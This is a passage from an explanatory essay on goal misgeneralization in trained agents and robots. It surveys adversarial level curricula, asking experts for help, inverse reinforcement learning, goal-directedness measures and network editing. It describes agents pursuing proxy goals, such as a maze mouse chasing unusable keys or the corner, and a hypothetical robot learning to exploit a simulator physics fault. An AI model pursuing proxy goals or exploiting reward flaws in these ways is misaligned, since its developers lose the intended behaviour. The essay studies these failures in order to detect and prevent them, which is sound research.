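In Keys and Chests, every chest needs a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and the mouse followed the proxy, taking long detours for keys it couldn't use.

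The simpler of the two regret-based methods, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. Sometimes it draws new levels, estimates the current policy's regret in them, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. At other times it trains the policy on stored levels. The second method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but not create one from an ordinary level.

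Both methods require a value for the best possible return in each level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which is feasible in small mazes, or used the highest return achieved in that level so far.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. With exact best returns, ACCEL was highly robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The other versions failed when these levels were too rare. Some trained mice still did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

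In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated best returns did worse than domain randomization. Suppose a level has three chests, but the mouse spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Ignoring the discount, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened all three. In an ordinary level where the mouse once opened three chests and now opens two on average, the estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore selects the ordinary level instead of the one that would correct the mouse's goal. ACCEL's edits then fill the store with more levels that don't correct the goal.

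Longer training with domain randomization helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when one level in a thousand was distinguishing, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When these levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps because they also evaluated levels they didn't train on.

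The share of distinguishing levels needed in training also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's observation recorded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the researchers recorded the dish only once, even domain randomization became fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing levels. So neither the 2 per cent from CoinRun nor the 10 per cent from the mazes is a safe rule for training a robot.

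### What a robot simulator would need

The guarantee assumes the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. A simulator has the exact position of every object, so a program can easily check whether the cup is on the mark, wherever the mark is. But engineers are more likely to notice reward mistakes in common scenes than in rare ones, and an adversary that searches for high regret could increase the effect of a rare mistake.

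For example, suppose a fault in the simulated physics lets the cup pass through a wall in one scene. The robot once earned 0.95 there by chance, though it could earn at most 0.6 without the fault. Until it learns to exploit the fault, its estimated regret is at least 0.35, so the adversary keeps selecting this scene and the robot learns to push cups at walls.

The training process must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. Prioritized level replay can only reuse levels that the generator has produced. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels. But someone had to make the cheese's position adjustable. If every mark in a robot simulator is a red sticker, the robot may learn to look for red stickers, and no adversary can correct this by moving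 them.

Distinguishing scenes are also much harder to collect on real hardware. If one scene in a thousand is distinguishing and each attempt takes two minutes, the robot meets one about every 33 hours. Engineers could set up these scenes deliberately, but they would first have to guess the proxy, and the adversary was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

For robots, the failure in Keys and Chests may be more informative than the success when the best returns were known exactly. Engineers can calculate the shortest route through a small maze, but they usually don't know the best possible return for carrying a cup across a cluttered table. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate that return. If that policy has also never learned to open the chests, its estimate will be too low.

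### When distinguishing levels are missing

Engineers can also tell the agent its goal in words, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as one alternative. Robots built on vision-language-action models already receive instructions, but these don't help if they don't affect what the robot does, and they had little effect on many of the models in Kadam and Parsa's survey.

Another option is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision-tree policies and tests one in a grid world with lava, where the goal is always in the top-right corner. The tree solved the training level, but its rules showed that the agent had not learned the general goal. This approach is promising for tasks with a few meaningful inputs, but a tree that works directly on camera images would probably be too large to read.

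The robot could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, which served as the expert, with the coin placed randomly. The first agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain.

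This helped even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and seldom when it passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of requests, probably because some of the help arrived before the mistake. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal representation of the screen did about as well as asking at random.

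To find out what better timing could achieve, the researchers trained two asking rules in the test levels. The rule that received the screen image triggered requests for help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other rule, which received only the first agent's internal representation, triggered requests less often when the coin was present (6.1 per cent) than when it was absent (13.4 per cent). It had apparently learned to trigger them near ledges, where coins often lay.

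Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's network does not seem to represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, and the agents of Langosco and colleagues touched misplaced coins more often than they would have by accident, so at least some CoinRun agents respond to them slightly. Still, an agent that hardly responds to the coin can't reliably detect that it has moved.

The theory of asking for help also depends on the ability to recognise what is new. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that risks catastrophe in every round and tries to maximise its chance of never causing one. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless,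 there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in environments with irreversible events. Under its algorithm, the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state is a good guide to similar states (local generalization). Whether this holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. If its measure leaves out the coin, the agent treats a level with the coin in the middle as familiar and doesn't ask for help.

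Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested a harder version in which the agent has no contact with the expert before deployment. At every step, the agent has to decide whether to act itself or let the expert act. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including simulated robot manipulation tasks. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible rule for handing over control.

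To choose a rule before deployment, the researchers tested on training tasks. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the agent in unfamiliar conditions, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. Engineers could do the same with a robot, but they need a rough idea of how badly the robot will perform in deployment to decide how weak the undertrained agent should be.

### Goals left over from earlier training

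Robots usually learn in stages, and a goal learned in one stage may persist through later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

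The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had left out when calculating the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But colour mattered more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Engineers can't assume that either pattern will hold for a new robot.

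Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second stage. They explain this with a model in which an object's value depends on the values of its features. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they add up to a fixed total, say 4.

An agent trained on red crosses then values red at 2 and crosses at 2. Training it next on red rings raises red from 2 to 3 and rings from 0 to 1. The value of crosses stays at 2, so a red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring only 4. The agent would still choose the red cross about 73 per cent of the time, although it trained on red rings last.

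In the full model, some features can also be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably matters less than the simplified example suggests.

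If these results carry over to robots, a robot first trained in scenes with the destination in one corner could keep some preference for that corner after later training in varied scenes. Brown and Young tested only small mazes, one network design and one run per training sequence, which is too little evidence to justify using their model to predict a real robot's preferences yet. Engineers could repeat the experiment with a simulated arm by changing the order of its training stages and recording where it takes a cup when two destinations are available.

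## Finding out what goal a trained robot has

Brown and Young offered their maze agents a choice between two objects. Engineers can use this test on a robot only if they know which two objects to offer. With a more general method, they would infer the goal from the robot's ordinary behaviour or find it inside the network.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it, reversing the usual problem of finding a policy for a given reward. When Ng and Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, they noted that many different rewards can explain the same policy.

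The simplest example is a constant reward. If a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does, and the task never ends, every policy has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so all of them are optimal. The hypothesis that the robot is indifferent to everything therefore fits any behaviour, and can't be used to predict what the robot will do.

A less obvious example is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

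$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the robot leaves a state, it loses whatever it gained on entering it. Over a whole attempt, these gains and losses cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. If attempts end, this requires $\Phi$ to be zero in the final state. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically.

Suppose the cup-carrying robot starts at a table, passes through a corridor and delivers the cup to the mark, which ends the attempt. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere.

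| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the table | 0 | 0 |
| Table to corridor | 0 | 4.5 |
| Corridor back to table | 0 | −5 |
| Corridor to mark | 1 | −4 |

We cannot tell the two rewards apart by observing an optimal robot, even though the one in the last column seems to favour corridors and penalise delivering cups. Going straight to the mark earns $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$, the same as under the original reward, and waiting at the table forever earns 0 under both.

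*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much different kinds of behaviour reveal about the reward, given unlimited data. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state. A policy that makes mistakes can reveal more, if it makes a mistake less often the more reward that mistake loses.

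For example, suppose the robot picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{10A}$, where $A$ is the advantage of the action under the best policy. In the corridor, turning back has an advantage of −0.19, so the robot turns back about 13 per cent of the time. If the reward for delivery were 2 instead of 1, it would turn back only about 2 per cent of the time. An observer can infer the size of the reward from the error rate only if they already know the 10 in the exponent, because doubling the reward and halving that number would produce the same behaviour.

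### Which ambiguities matter

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, so an engineer who infers the strange reward in the table will still correctly predict what the robot does in a new building.

Another ambiguity is dangerous. Suppose the robot can put the cup on a narrow shelf, and in training 10 per cent of attempts end in a spill. Its behaviour depends only on the average reward for trying, so all three rewards below explain that behaviour equally well. In the new building the shelf is wet, and half the attempts end in a spill.

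| Reward for success | Reward for a spill | Average in training | Average with a wet shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3.625 | −23.625 | 0.9 | −10 |
| −1.375 | 21.375 | 0.9 | 10 |

According to the second row, the robot should now avoid the shelf, but according to the third, it should seek the shelf out. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. They point out that moving from a simulator to the real world is such a change. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Such rewards are natural for a robot, since people care whether the cup spilled.

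States the robot never reached in training are no more help, because the reward inferred there depends on the inductive bias of the inference algorithm. If the cheese was always in the corner, a program that watches the mouse has the same difficulty as the training process did in telling whether the goal is the cheese or the corner, and it may settle on the wrong one or on neither.

Watching the robot in several environments helps. Its behaviour on the dry shelf can determine one average of the two rewards, and its behaviour on the wet shelf can determine a different one. Together, these averages are enough to work out both rewards. This works only if the robot's mistakes reveal the size of the averages, and the engineers have to run the robot on the wet shelf first, which they were hoping to avoid.

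All of this assumes that the engineers correctly model how the robot's behaviour follows from its goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider what happens when that model is wrong. They focus on inferring what people want, and they doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that learning the goal and the model of behaviour together from one stream of data always allows degenerate answers. For example, a robot that reliably delivers cups could be a good planner that aims to deliver them, or a planner that aims not to deliver them and always chooses the worst action for that aim.

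Engineers know more about a robot than psychologists know about people, because they have its network and its training record. But a trained policy is not optimal, and nobody has shown that its mistakes become rarer as they become more serious.

### Agent or device

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a goal even for a system that has none. A falling stone would come out as wanting to reach the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask first whether a goal is a useful description at all. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization uses the same comparison. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent, given its path $\tau$, is

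$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)}$$

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was one of the balloons, and it usually took a shortest route there. A device reacted only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. Even such a simple device can follow any of about $10^{14}$ fixed rules.

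When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation, by about 98,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. This longer trip was stronger evidence because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. The device explanation was more probable when the triangle followed the walls and when it moved at random, though for random movement its probability was only 92 per cent.

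On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Orseau and colleagues classed it as an agent only when they allowed agents to switch goals. Without that option, the device explanation was far better. If a test allows only one fixed goal, researchers could conclude that a network like Langosco's, which went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, has no goal.

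Whether a system appears to have a goal also depends on where it is tested. In an open room, "go to the top-left corner" and "move up or left unless a wall blocks the way" predict the same behaviour from a mouse. Only a maze with detours can tell them apart. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to an observer's assumptions, and they describe their definition of agency as "relative" in the paper's full title.

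### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two categories with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a policy $\pi$ by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

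Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is an imperfect planner for $U$ that is otherwise as random as possible. It acts at random when $\beta$ is zero and optimally when $\beta$ is infinite. The formula uses the $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ best predicts the policy, so an agent can have a goal even if it pursues that goal imperfectly.

In their simplest example, a mouse chooses once between left and right, and walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8 and has an average log score of −0.50. Random guessing scores −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would have the maximum MEG of 0.69. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

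Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the policy cannot affect. A policy that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign to the score of policies that do worse than chance would distinguish the two.

How well MEG identifies a goal depends heavily on the test levels. Suppose a mouse always goes left, and the cheese is on the left in 99 per cent of levels. Its MEG is 0.69 for the goal "go left" and 0.64 for the goal "get the cheese", so the two are hard to tell apart. If the cheese is on either side equally often, the scores are 0.69 and 0. If the cheese is always on the right, both scores are 0.69 again, because MEG scores consistently avoiding the cheese as highly as consistently getting it. An even mix of levels therefore identifies the goal,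 but levels with the cheese always on the right do so only if the engineers also record whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge, a goal square in the corner, and wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. The optimal policy had a MEG score of 37.8 for the true reward. A policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time scored only 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. The first drop is surprisingly large for so little noise, probably because the imperfect planner in the formula rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas these policies acted at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

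The researchers also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. With that function, the policy that took random actions 10 per cent of the time scored 26.1, more than ten times its score for the reward it followed the other 90 per cent of the time. So a high score doesn't show that the best-fitting utility function produced the behaviour.

Making the goal region larger generally lowered the score for the true reward, because success is weaker evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy. The score fell from 37.8 for one square to 21.4 for two and 16.8 for three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 for four. The searched utility kept scoring between about 32 and 35, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were the only goal.

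To compute MEG, engineers have to run other policies in the same environment, which is expensive with a real robot. They also have to decide which variables the goal might concern. If the list of possible utilities is rich enough, a fixed policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions. A robot may also appear to have no goal if its goal involves something nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score holds only for the situations in which it was measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places.

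Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It is unclear, for example, whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or the end of its hunger, and whether it would count as reaching the goal if the cheese could only be eaten tomorrow. They also note that the usual models treat the agent as if it acted alone. Once two mice react to each other, each one's best move depends on what the other expects, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. The same problem arises with a robot that hands cups to people.

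The objection is strong against anyone who wants a single number for how much of an agent a robot is, but weaker against an engineer who only wants to predict what the robot will do. The goals "this cheese" and "any cheese" lead to different behaviour when someone swaps the cheese, and a test can include a swap. But no list of tests will cover every such distinction, so the engineer has to choose to test the distinctions that could lead to harm.

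Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a suggestion from Everitt and colleagues that is especially useful for robots. The method is to first measure what a system can do, then calculate the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compare that with what it does. This would distinguish an arm that drops cups because its gripper is weak from one that has no goal of holding on to them.

### What a capable agent must know

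Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead recover the model from a policy and its goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticises the use of "world model" in several senses. Here it means an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

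The theorem is about agents that accept goals as instructions, including long sequences of subgoals. Suppose a robot arm grips a cup successfully with a probability that engineers don't know. They give it a goal that it can meet either by rising first and then succeeding in at most $k$ of its next 100 grips, or by sinking first and then succeeding in more than $k$. A competent arm picks the option that is more likely to meet the goal. By varying $k$ and noting where the first move changes, the engineers can estimate how often the arm's grip succeeds without observing any grips.

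If the agent's chance of reaching any goal of up to $n$ steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, the error of the recovered probability $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.8$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.06. An agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent ($\delta = 0.9$) reaches the same accuracy at $n = 901$. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

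The bound is less informative for rare events. If the cup slips once in 1,000 grips, the bound for $n = 101$ is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of a slip. A robot could therefore meet the bound without having learned about rare accidents, which may be the ones its owners care about most.

The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover the staircase. It also assumes a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state. It also allows random policies if $\delta$ is below one half, though with a somewhat weaker bound. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent is competent on average over the goals, but finds that the recovered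 model covers what an action would do and not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

Most robot controllers are far from meeting the conditions. A walking policy that accepts only a target speed can't be given a bet about its own footsteps as a goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for goals about the next step need not contain any recoverable model. Kadam and Parsa found that robots that accept instructions in words often ignore them.

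The theorem doesn't reveal the robot's own goal, because the engineers supply the goal it uses. A mouse that runs to the corner when they tell it to reach the cheese fails the competence condition. The recovered model could help indirectly, by showing whether a robot that pushed a cup off the table could have predicted the fall. If it could, the robot may have been careless or may have intended the cup to fall.

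### Editing the network

Behaviour can only narrow down the candidate goals, so some researchers examine the network itself. A network may record where the cheese is without using that information, so finding it there isn't enough. Researchers get better evidence by changing part of the network's activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected.

The 2023 study of one of Langosco's maze networks found eleven channels, which are maps of the maze inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. Changing the activity in these channels partly steered the mouse towards places without any cheese. This is fairly direct evidence that the network used a movable representation of a target. But the network also had a separate tendency to head for the top-right corner, so an engineer who had found only the cheese channels would have mispredicted the mouse's behaviour in many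 mazes.

Richens and colleagues cite later evidence, from Bush and colleagues in 2025, that agents can learn to plan without being given a model. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. Bush and colleagues could read the agent's intended routes from its internal activity before it moved, and editing that activity changed its moves accordingly. In a second study that year, Taufeeque and colleagues described part of the mechanism. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drops those that run into obstacles.

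A readable plan lets researchers predict behaviour, but only in the short term. It could show that a mouse is about to go to the corner of its current maze. To predict what the mouse would do in a different maze, they would still need to know how the network chooses where the route ends.

Robot models are harder to study. In 2025 Häon and colleagues searched two vision-language-action models, π0 and OpenVLA, for internal activity related to words about speed and direction. Strengthening this activity changed how the robot moved, in simulation and on a physical arm, without retraining. So the models keep some of the meaning they learned from text after being trained on movements, and it still affects what the robot does. But the experiments changed the manner of moving, and making an arm move faster doesn't reveal whether it is carrying the cup to the mark or to the corner.

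Some of the tools researchers use on language models need large, varied datasets, but public robot datasets are small and narrow. Researchers could at least use a sudden rise in the local learning coefficient during training to choose which saved versions of a network to compare.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to the assumption that goals correspond to distinct states of a network, which someone can list in advance and then look for. The maze network partly supports this objection, since its behaviour came from several tendencies that depended on the maze. But editing needs only a specific, falsifiable claim, such as "this activity marks the destination", not a complete list of goals.

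### Predicting before trying

None of the studies described here predicted what goal a physical robot would pursue in a new situation and then tested the prediction. Brown and Young came closest, because their model predicted the choices of maze agents they had not fitted it to, but those choices were all of one kind. The editing experiments also tested predictions, but about networks the researchers had just altered.

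In a fair test, engineers could train a dozen robot arms to carry cups, some with the destination always in one corner, some with it anywhere, and some with a mixture, then freeze the networks. One team receives the networks and recordings from the training scenes, without knowing how each arm was trained. A second team builds new scenes in which the plausible goals would lead to different movements. Before anyone runs the arms in these scenes, the first team writes down how likely each arm is to put the cup in each possible place, as a probability.

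Every new scene needs to be paired with one in which the possible goals lead to the same behaviour. If an arm also fails there, it probably lacks the skill, and its failure is weak evidence about its goal. The number of arms matters more than the number of scenes. Guessing between two destinations would get at least 15 of 20 independent predictions right only about 2 per cent of the time. But 20 scenes with one arm may all test the same habit, so a single lucky guess about that arm could make all 20 predictions right.

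The log score from MEG would be adequate for scoring the predictions. In the mouse example, a probability of 0.8 that was right 80 per cent of the time beat random guessing by 0.19. However, MEG fits $\beta$, and sometimes the utility function, after the behaviour it scores has been observed, whereas here the team has to commit to its predictions beforehand.

It should also compete against simple alternatives. One is to predict that every arm will do what its designers intended, and another is to predict that every arm will repeat the movement from the most similar training scene. A third team could get only the recordings, with no access to the networks. If the team with the networks doesn't predict better than that team, examining the networks has added nothing to what the recordings already showed.
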